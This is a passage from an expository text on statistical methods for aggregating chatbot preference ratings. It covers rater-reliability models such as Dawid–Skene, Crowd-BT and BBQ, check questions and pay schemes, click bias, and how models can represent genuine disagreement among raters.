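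2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate how often each rater errs.

Suppose raters A, B and C each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as accurate or inaccurate. All three agree on 49 answers. A is the odd one out on 9, B on 9 and C on 33. Suppose also that both labels are equally common and that raters err equally often in each direction. The estimated error rates then change as follows:

| | A | B | C |
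|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9.0% | 9.0% | 33.0% |
| After one update | 9.9% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| After two updates | 10.0% | 10.0% | 39.7% |
| Final estimate | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The majority vote makes C look better than C is, because C's own vote helps form the majority. When A disagrees with B and C, the votes of A and B cancel out because those two raters are equally reliable, so only C's vote affects the result. At the first error rates, the majority therefore has only a 67% chance of being right. The second step counts the item as 0.67 of an error for A and 0.33 of an error each for B and C.

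The final labels are the same as the majority's, but we now know how far to trust each one. When A and B outvote C, the label is right 98% of the time. When A and B disagree and C breaks the tie, the label is right only 60% of the time. A project could send those 18 answers to a fourth rater and leave the other 82 alone.

The full model gives each rater a table of error rates, with one row for each true category. Unlike a single error rate, the table shows whether a rater makes one kind of mistake more often than another. For example, a rater might accept 95% of accurate answers but also 40% of inaccurate ones. If this rater rejects an answer, the odds that it is inaccurate go up twelvefold (0.60 / 0.05), but if the rater accepts it, the odds that it is accurate go up only 2.4 times (0.95 / 0.40).

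The method needs more than two raters. If two raters agree on 80% of items, each might err 11.3% of the time, or one might be perfect and the other wrong 20% of the time. Even with three raters, the model would fit the data equally well if we swapped all the inferred labels and gave A, B and C error rates of 90%, 90% and 60%, so the method must assume that most raters do better than chance. It also assumes that raters err independently, so if most of them share a misconception, the one who avoids it will look careless.

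Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that with small samples the standard procedure often estimates an error rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which is seldom plausible. By default, their software adds a weak prior belief to each row of the table, equivalent to about eight imaginary judgments, 60% of them correct. If we knew the true answers, a rater who got five out of five right would then have an estimated accuracy of about 75%.

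### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid and Skene's method sorts items into categories. For comparisons, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which gives each rater a reliability *r*, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. If *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability that item *i* beats item *j*, then

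P(this rater picks *i*) = *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 80%, a rater with *r* = 1 picks *i* 80% of the time. A guesser has *r* = 0.5 and picks *i* half the time whatever *p* is, so their answers have no effect on the scores. A rater with *r* = 0 picks *i* only 20% of the time. This rater might have misread the instructions and chosen the worse item each time, and the model in effect reverses their answers.

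The software alternates between fitting the item scores with the raters' reliabilities held fixed and fitting the reliabilities with the scores held fixed. To keep the scores finite, it also adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one.

This procedure can settle on a wrong solution, so its initial estimates of rater reliability matter. In one simulation, 100 raters made 4,000 comparisons among 100 items. When the raters' average reliability was 0.67, Crowd-BT put 87% of pairs in the right order, compared with 80% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When the average was 0.33, so that most answers were wrong, Crowd-BT ordered only 11% of pairs correctly if it started by assuming that every rater was reliable. It ordered 90% correctly when the initial estimates came from each rater's results on five pairs with known answers.

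The gain was smaller with real people. On a crowdsourcing site, 624 raters made 12,728 comparisons, each time judging which of two documents was harder to read. The 491 documents already had official reading levels, which served as the answer key. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model 68.2%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the majority vote on each pair lowered its score to 66.9%, probably because a 3–2 vote then counts as much as a unanimous one. Most of these raters were good, and Crowd-BT estimated that about half were perfect, so there was little carelessness to correct.

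Nobody in that study made more than 40 comparisons. If a rater agrees with the consensus on 80% of 40 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so an estimate of one person's reliability is very rough. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, tried to deal with this by adding priors for both items and raters. Their model, BBQ, supposes that a rater judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin:

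P(this rater picks *i*) = η*p* + (1 − η)/2.

This is Crowd-BT with *r* = (1 + η)/2, so *r* can't fall below 0.5. The model can therefore give a rater's answers no weight, but it can't treat them as reversed.

They repeatedly drew random samples of the raters, with replacement, and checked how often each method put the right item in first place:

| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry with a prior | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
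|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (HUMAINE dataset) | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Image compression, screened raters | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

On the first two datasets, Crowd-BT did worse than a model that treats all raters alike. With unscreened raters, BBQ did much better than both, but screening people for eyesight and display quality made a far larger difference than the choice of model. The methods differed mainly in which item they ranked first. With unscreened raters, the rank correlation between the whole ranking and the reference was 0.84 for all three. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.

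To validate their estimates of rater quality, Aczel and colleagues show that raters with high estimates agreed more with the final ranking. This is nearly inevitable, because the model estimates quality from agreement. An independent test would compare the estimates with data the model hadn't used, such as the raters' accuracy on questions with known answers.

Some models treat unreliable raters as insensitive rather than careless. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests Crowd-BT alongside models that give each rater their own level of noise, as if some people perceived every difference between items more faintly. Easy questions are much better at exposing inattention than poor judgment. For example, when two items' scores differ by 1, a rater who flips a coin half the time and a rater who perceives every gap at half its size both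 pick the better item about 62% of the time. When the scores differ by 4, the coin-flipper picks it 74% of the time and the insensitive rater 88%.

### Choosing whom to ask next

A project that estimates raters' reliability as it goes can also send fewer questions to poor raters. Chen, Bennett and colleagues choose the pair and the rater together, and give extra weight to questions that reveal how good a rater is. Without that extra weight, accuracy in their simulations rose quickly and then fell, because the software assigned many pairs to bad raters without detecting them.

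They report that active selection reached 90% of the best accuracy on the reading task with 3% of the comparisons, or fewer than 400. The best accuracy was 69.8%, so 90% of it is about 63%. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so active selection got about two thirds of the way from chance to the best result, which is still a lot for so few comparisons.

*Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that permanently drops inaccurate raters. It inserts items into a ranked list one at a time. Once an item's position is established with high confidence, the algorithm checks each rater's earlier answers against that position and removes raters who are clearly less accurate than the best one.

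Finding the good raters can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed if such raters are rare. When raters are right ½ + Δ of the time, that number grows with 1/Δ², as in the earlier results on exact ranking. Suppose one rater in ten is right 95% of the time and the others 55%. Their average Δ is 0.09, against 0.45 for the best rater, so asking raters at random takes about 25 times as many comparisons as asking only the best one. The theory assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every pair, and the experiments used artificial data. In a real project, relying on one person would also mean adopting that person's tastes.

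### Check questions for paid raters

A company that employs raters can test them directly. The usual method is for an expert to judge a sample of each rater's pairs and count how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works badly for preferences. In their model, a rater is careful with probability η and otherwise flips a coin, as in BBQ. If careful people prefer the first answer with probability *p* and the expert prefers it with probability *p*ₑ, the rater and the expert agree with probability

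(1 + *c*η) / 2, where *c* = 4(*p* − ½)(*p*ₑ − ½).

For many pairs, *c* is the average of their individual values. If both probabilities are 70%, *c* is only 0.16, so a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a guesser.

One proposal is to ask the rater some of the same questions twice. A careful rater should usually give the same answer both times, even on a matter of taste where the expert would disagree. If δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater changes their mind, the two answers match with probability (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2.

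The table applies these formulas to a rater who is always careful and one who is careful 80% of the time. The last column estimates how many checks it takes to tell them apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, pairs that split people 70–30 | 58% | 56% | 10,000 |
| Repeated question, careful raters repeat 95% of answers | 95% | 86% | 110 |
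| Repeated question, careful raters repeat 68% of answers | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |
| Expert, pairs that split people 97–3 | 94% | 85% | 120 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the minimum number of samples that would have to be inspected per rater on four real preference datasets, taking *p* from reward models or from the datasets themselves. On three of the datasets, even a test that made perfect use of these probabilities would need 100 to 500 samples. For a rater who makes 1,000 judgments a week, that could mean checking a few hundred of them every week. They point out that a company with enough expert time for this could have the experts do the annotation instead. The fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, needed far fewer samples.

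Their case for repeated questions depends on careful people being consistent. Some of their calculations set δ at 0.02, which means a careful rater repeats 99% of answers, but people in the small three-day test described earlier repeated only 68% of their choices. If those people were all careful, repeated questions would still be more informative than an expert's opinion on 70–30 pairs, but a project would need far more of them than the 95% row suggests.

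Repeated questions also fail to catch raters who use a shortcut that gives consistent choices. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either will pass every time. So will one who always picks the left-hand answer, unless the second showing swaps the sides.

**Questions with known answers.** Most preference questions have no agreed answer, but the company can also check raters with the few that do, often called golden questions (last row of the table). *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a good one. Nearly everyone who pays attention should give the same answer, and the question should look like all the others, so that raters can't make an effort only on the checks.

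To find such questions with little effort, Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to estimate *p* for every pair and keep the pairs where the estimate is furthest from 50%. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded one in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. It can still be confidently wrong, such as when a long answer contains a hidden mistake, so people should review the candidates before using them, as the researchers suggest. They recommend a pool of between a few tens and a hundred questions.

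They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to pick the safer of two chatbot answers in nine pairs. Two of the nine were checks. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking golden questions as checks, and the other half saw the same questions with an instruction such as "Please select Response 1" in them. Everyone knew that getting the checks right would earn a bonus worth half the base payment.

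| Type of check | Accuracy on other questions, passed both checks | Accuracy on other questions, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between raters who passed and those who failed was 11.1 percentage points for golden questions and 7.0 for explicit instructions, and the paper concludes from this that golden questions are better at identifying good raters. But each person answered only seven other questions. Even with the best possible split between passing and failing raters, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 5 points, so this experiment can't establish a 4-point advantage. The other questions also had fairly clear answers, so the results don't show how well either check predicts judgment on close pairs.

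Two check questions are too few to judge an individual rater. A careful rater who answers 92% of check questions correctly will fail at least one of the two 15% of the time, while a guesser will pass both 25% of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, the careful rater passes 96% of the time and the guesser 5%.

### Paying for care

Checks can also determine pay. The two papers from 2025 treat this as a contract theory problem in which a company can't see how hard a rater works and can only base pay on the results of *n* checks. Raters choose the effort that suits them best, and they dislike income that depends on luck, so the company has to pay them extra for that risk.

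Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two schemes. The first pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, such as 45 consistent answers out of 50. The second pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. For each scheme, they calculate how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it saw the rater's effort directly. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is

bonus: 1 / √(*n* log *n*)

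proportional pay: 1 / *n*.

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to 44% of its former size under the bonus scheme and to 25% under proportional pay. The shortfall shrinks more slowly under the bonus scheme because, as the test becomes more precise, raters can ease off and stay just above the threshold, which leaves some risk of missing the bonus through bad luck.

If raters could choose only among a few distinct levels of effort, the bonus scheme would approach the ideal much faster, because a precise test could easily distinguish those levels. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider a continuous choice more realistic. Bonuses may still have a practical advantage. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a threshold gives the company more control over effort, whereas proportional pay doesn't guarantee any particular level.

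Neither paper compared pay schemes on human raters. The Prolific experiment offered everyone the same bonus, so the results can't show how much the bonus improved anyone's work. The theory also assumes that pay affects only effort. But raters who earn more by agreeing with an expert or with the majority have a reason to guess what others will say instead of reporting what they think.

### Users as raters

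Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from users, who sometimes see two answers to their question and can click on the one they prefer. Users know what they wanted, but many may click at random to dismiss the comparison. Companies can't easily use golden questions or repeats, because users write their own prompts and don't have to answer twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while those who click at random will pick it half the time. If the stronger model truly wins a share μ of comparisons, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

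½ + η(μ − ½).

Like the models above, this method treats the choices as a mixture of careful ones and coin flips. It needs only a record of which model each user chose, so nobody has to read the answers.

The company can't use the formula alone to separate a user's attentiveness from the gap between the models. If μ is 0.6 and a user is fully attentive (η = 1), the user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. If μ is 1 and η is 0.2, the probability is again ½ + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60%. The company must therefore estimate μ separately, and Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few tens of comparisons. With 50 comparisons and a true μ of 0.7, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so a larger sample would be safer.

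Suppose we know that μ is 0.7, and a user picks the stronger model 14 times out of 20. The probability of this exact sequence of choices is 0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁶ for a fully attentive user and 0.5²⁰ for someone guessing. The first number is 5.2 times the second. If we assume the two kinds of user are equally common, this user is about five times as likely to be fully attentive as to be guessing.

Twenty choices per user are too few for a reliable filter. Keeping only users who picked the stronger model at least 14 times would remove 94% of guessers but also 39% of fully attentive users. If each user made 50 choices and had to pick the stronger model at least 30 times, the filter would remove about 90% of guessers and only 5% of fully attentive users.

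Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A simulated user picked the answer that a reward model scored higher with probability η, the user's attentiveness, and otherwise chose at random. They estimated each user's attentiveness, kept the top 80%, and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on those users' choices with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting version for one mix of users, with different pairs of models supplying the answers. The last column shows the results of filtering by the users' true attentiveness instead of the estimates.

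| Stronger model's win rate (μ) | No filter | Estimated attentiveness | True attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering did not help when the two models were equally good, because attentive and inattentive users then showed the same pattern of choices. In four tests with a very weak second model, across two sets of prompts and two mixes of users, the gain ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points.

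The filter works in these experiments, where simulated users behave as the model assumes, but real users may not behave that way. Their attention probably varies from one prompt to the next, as Cai and Li acknowledge, and they may read short answers carefully but skim long ones. Another drawback is that the company must show real users answers from a model it knows to be worse.

### What search engines learned from clicks

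Search engines faced a similar problem earlier, because people click on results without meaning to rate them. Clicks are subject to position bias, meaning they depend partly on where a result appears. Most people look at the top of the page first and many never reach the bottom, so a mediocre result in first place can collect more clicks than an excellent one in fifth. A ranking model trained on raw clicks would learn to repeat the search engine's existing order.

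The standard correction separates looking from choosing:

P(click) = P(the user examines that position) × P(the user clicks, having examined the result).

Suppose users click the first result 30% of the time and the fifth result 9% of the time. If everyone examines the first result but only 20% examine the fifth, the click rate among users who examine each result is 30% for the first and 9 / 20 = 45% for the fifth, so the fifth is more attractive. Training weights each click in proportion to 1 / P(examination), so a click on the fifth result counts five times as much as a click on the first.

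The search engine can estimate the examination probabilities by randomly swapping results between positions for a small share of searches. If the same results get 20 clicks per 100 showings at the top and 8 in third place, users examine third place about 40% as often as the top. The correction is less reliable far down the page, where a few accidental clicks can get very large weights.

Interleaving avoids these estimates when the aim is only to find out which of two ranking systems users prefer. In team-draft interleaving, the search engine builds one list from both systems:

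1. A coin flip decides which system picks first.
2. That system adds its highest-ranked result, and then the other adds its highest-ranked result that isn't already in the list.
3. The engine flips the coin again for the next two places, and continues until the list is full.
4. Each click counts for the system that supplied the result, and the system with more clicks wins the search.

Both systems have the same chance of supplying the top result, so position bias favours neither over many searches. Each user also judges both systems at once, so a person who clicks on everything affects both totals. If each system were tried by a separate group of users, that person would affect only one.

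A chatbot's comparison screen has only two positions, and the company can randomize which answer appears on which side. A user who always clicks on the left will then pick the stronger model about half the time, and Cai and Li's filter will classify that user as a guesser. Neither randomization nor interleaving corrects for things other than position that attract clicks, such as a misleading title.

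### Careless, or just different?

Most of these methods measure carelessness by disagreement with an expert, other raters or the expected winner. They can therefore misclassify a careful rater with unusual preferences as careless.

Crowd-BT can go further and reverse such a person's answers. Suppose 70 raters always prefer a concise answer to a detailed one, and the other 30 always prefer the detailed one. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives a 70–30 split. Crowd-BT can fit the data perfectly by giving the first group a reliability of 1, the second group a reliability of 0, and the concise answer a very large lead. It then treats the 30 as having misunderstood the task and counts their votes for the detailed answer as votes for the concise one. BBQ can't reverse their votes, but it can ignore them, which leads to nearly the same conclusion, that careful people all prefer concise answers.

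Paid projects can test whether dissenters are guessing before they exclude anyone. If the 30 dissenters judge the same pairs again, with the sides swapped, they will make the same choices, while guessers will match their earlier answers only half the time. The dissenters should also pass check questions that people of all tastes answer the same way, such as choosing between a relevant answer and one on a different subject.

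Careless raters are harder to identify in user data because the company can't ask users these follow-up questions. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that the stronger model's true win rate is the same for every user. But a user who wants short answers may sincerely prefer the weaker model half the time if its answers are shorter. After 50 careful choices, this user will have picked each model about 25 times, just as a guesser would.

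Cai and Li suggest grouping users, or taking their prompts into account, so that different groups can have different win rates. This helps if people who want short answers also ask recognizably different questions. If they don't, the filter will remove many of them, and the language model will train on data that understates how many people want short answers.

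## Disagreement that is not error

Some disagreement persists even when careful raters judge the same answers again. Raters may agree that answer A is more accurate and answer B is easier to follow, but weigh those qualities differently. They may also interpret an unclear prompt differently or hold different values, for example about whether a chatbot should offer religious comfort to someone who is grieving. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls such cases "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

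### Why single votes can't reveal it

If each person votes once, a 60–40 split between A and B could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or that everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model scores A above B by the same amount in both cases, log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

We can distinguish the two cases by asking the same people again. In the first case, everyone gives the same answer both times, while in the second, a person's two answers match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

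Most real populations probably fall between these extremes. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that person *i* picks A, then

variance of *p*ᵢ = (agreement with oneself − agreement with others) / 2.

When people split 60–40 between two options, two different people agree 52% of the time. If people repeat their own answers 76% of the time, the variance across people in the probability of choosing a given option is 0.12, half of the 0.24 it would be if everyone always repeated their answer.

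Raters often give inconsistent answers when asked the same question twice, even though those who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Letting raters express doubt is an easier way to learn why they disagree. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and could choose several labels. They chose only one label in 83% of responses. Much of the variation therefore came from people who each saw one clear answer but disagreed about which it was.

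### What a single score represents

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the safer one.

They prove that when there is hidden context, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their Borda count, which here means an item's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting system that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a separate score for each item. It uses the fitting rule described earlier, that each item's expected wins must equal its actual wins. When all items face the same opponents, an item with more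 wins must have a higher score, even if the model predicts individual pairs badly.

The Borda count does not account for how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users (a benefit of −1) and very valuable to the other 20% (+10). Including it has an average benefit of +1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the trained chatbot leaves it out.

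In that example the majority outvotes the minority. But an answer can have the highest average benefit, win a majority against every rival and still not get the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct such a case with three answers:

| | Benefit of A | Benefit of B | Benefit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
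| Average benefit | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. B has the highest average win rate, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it about 0.15 higher than A and predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C, the model would rank A first.

Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% who like A falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would win.

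No method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using comparisons alone. Suppose people compare an answer with an alternative that is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half gain 3 from the answer and half lose 1, for an average of +1. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average of −1. The votes split evenly in both populations.

Ratings could reveal the difference, because a model fitted to them by least squares learns the average benefit. This works only if everyone means the same thing by a given number, and the specialists in Chinese painting showed how differently people can use a scale. An average also gives extra weight to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous.

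The Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average benefits if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. Tiredness might come close to meeting this condition, but religious differences don't, because they matter a great deal for some answers and not at all for others. Real reward models also share one network across all answers and are trained on few comparisons of each, so they may only roughly follow the Borda count.

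### How much disagreement is of this kind?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, raters favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

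| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The number of split pairs doesn't establish this, because MultiPref's four raters would still split on about 40% of pairs if they all had the same preferences but each made independent errors on 12% of two-way choices.

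The list of causes is better evidence, but the researchers inferred them from the answers and did not ask the raters to judge the pairs again. A difference in length can lead two raters to disagree, but it can also lead one rater to judge the same pair inconsistently. Having the same raters judge a sample of the pairs again would show how much of the disagreement persists.

**Conflicting principles.** In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often raters have room to disagree. They had GPT-4o judge which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles for chatbots, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The answer pairs came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, conflict if principles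 favour different answers, and indifference if none favours either.

Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. To see how raters settled these conflicts, Buyl and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, counting a win for a principle whenever the rater chose the answer it favoured. No principle won every time. Raters of the Anthropic data gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the lowest to being helpful or obedient and protecting free speech.

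Raters also went against a consensus of the principles in 28.9% of such pairs in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some raters may have had good reasons that the 21 principles don't cover, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some answers. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is expected because they were checked against its own judgments.

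This study doesn't show whether different raters rank the principles differently. It pools everyone's choices, and the Anthropic dataset has one rater per prompt and doesn't record which rater made which choice.

### Datasets that record who the raters are

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that records such disagreement. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions divide. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn one person's preferences.

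Before collecting the data, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants picked one of four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, including on whether an answer should reflect traditional or secular values.

Ordinary preference data would have missed much of this variation because the answers were too alike. When language models wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one answer expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across 21 models. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. A dataset can therefore show high agreement because raters never saw the answer that some of them would have preferred.

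Annotators' demographics don't always explain their disagreement. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), agreement was about equally low in the toxicity and chatbot safety datasets, with alphas of 0.27 and 0.24, but demographics predicted ratings well only for toxicity. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged what to do in each situation, and the average tendency to favour a given trait was similar across demographic groups.

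Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that individuals think like their group. They cite evidence that people's moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background does. A project might therefore learn more by asking raters what they want from a chatbot than by asking their age and nationality.

### Asking clearer questions

Some stable disagreement disappears when the question is clearer. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer describes itself as a robust, scalable database server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Raters who choose differently may have different ideas of what the user wanted. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) likewise found that people often gave different labels because they were answering different implicit questions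 about the same text. The developer can add context to the prompt or ask raters to write down how they understood it.

Even small changes in the wording of guidelines can lower agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although raters confirmed that the task was the same. In its own study of ten annotators, kappa fell by 0.07.

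Instructions can also produce agreement by settling a matter of taste, as HelpSteer2's tie-breaking rule in favour of shorter answers does.

**Asking a separate question for each criterion** helps when raters agree on the answers but weigh the criteria differently. Two raters may agree that A is more accurate and B is clearer, yet disagree about which is better overall. Separate questions record both points of agreement, and the developer can then decide openly which criterion matters more. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), a study of how pairs of sentences relate, raters who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label.

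PKU-SafeRLHF records which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer, so it can show how much the question matters. Buyl and colleagues inferred a ranking of the 21 principles from each set of choices. The overall ranking ordered 26% of pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking, and 32% differently from the safety ranking.

Combining the criteria without recording which one applied can be harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on judgments of helpfulness, judgments of harmlessness, and a mixture of both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for the mixed model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying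 helpful answers, so a developer would also need the helpfulness model and a rule for combining the two.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

A reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version of distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, the model gives each answer an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

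Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula resembles Thurstone's full model, except that the spread can reflect differences between people as well as random error.

The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture, so the model detected the conflict without being told which criterion each rater had used. Judging each answer by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of its distribution, also reduced jailbreaks. With another version of the method, the model scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, about half the rate of the ordinary mixed model, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

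The conflict in this test was partly artificial. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, because otherwise the criterion could have been inferred from the type of prompt. A large spread can also have more than one cause, and with one vote per pair, this method too can fail to distinguish firm disagreement from random error.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a similar model on more information, using several raters' judgments of each pair, including how strong each preference was. In their model, a rater calls a tie if the difference between the two answers' scores is below 0.5, and calls one answer much better if it is at least 1.5. Suppose the difference averages zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, 68% of raters should call a tie and almost none should call either answer much better. If its standard deviation is 3, only 13% should call a tie,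 while 31% should call the first answer much better and 31% the second. The standard deviation therefore distinguishes pairs that raters find about equal from pairs they disagree about.

On MultiPref, the model chose the preferred answer as accurately as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, at about 66%. But given one pair that strongly divided raters and one on which they agreed, it identified the divisive pair 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the Bradley–Terry model and 50% for guessing. That is probably good enough to choose pairs for a second look, but not to replace asking several people.

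### Modelling people and groups

Other models predict how a particular person or group would answer. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. One shares most of a neural network among all raters but gives each rater a separate final layer. The other represents each rater by a list of numbers and combines it with a representation of the item. The second design works better when thousands of raters have each made only a few judgments. Many of these models use partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for a person with little data towards the average for similar people. A related system, Jury Learning, predicts individual votes and lets the developer choose the make-up of the "jury".

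A model can also find groups of raters from their choices, without demographic data. Suppose 60% of raters pick the shorter answer 80% of the time, and the other 40% pick it 20% of the time. If a rater picks the shorter answer once, there is an 86% chance that they belong to the first group. If they pick it in four of five comparisons, the chance is 99%. This method requires several judgments from each rater and a record of who made them.

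In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) model groups by country. They took survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries and used language models to turn them into about 500,000 invented prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training a separate model for each of five countries brought each model's answers closer to its country's cultural profile, reducing the average error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives.

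The survey respondents never saw the chatbot answers attributed to them. The language models were also given each respondent's demographic profile, so stereotypes could have influenced the data, although the researchers checked samples for this. In one test, 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan judged which answer was more typical of their country's values, not which they preferred. A model that represents a country well on average may still suit many of its people poorly.

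### One rubric or many preferences?

The case for one agreed rubric is that a chatbot often has to follow a single policy, and somebody has to choose it. If the developer writes down when the chatbot should refuse a request, others can read and criticize the rule. If the developer leaves the decision to raters, the policy depends on who was hired and what they cared about at the time. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges who have wide discretion but don't have to give reasons or face an appeal. A rubric also makes mistakes easier to identify, because it provides a standard to check ratings against.

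Even with a rubric, raters would have to use their own judgment on some pairs. Buyl and colleagues' principles conflicted in up to a fifth of pairs and gave no guidance in others. The people who write the rubric may also overlook something that matters to other people, and high agreement among raters who follow it can hide that omission.

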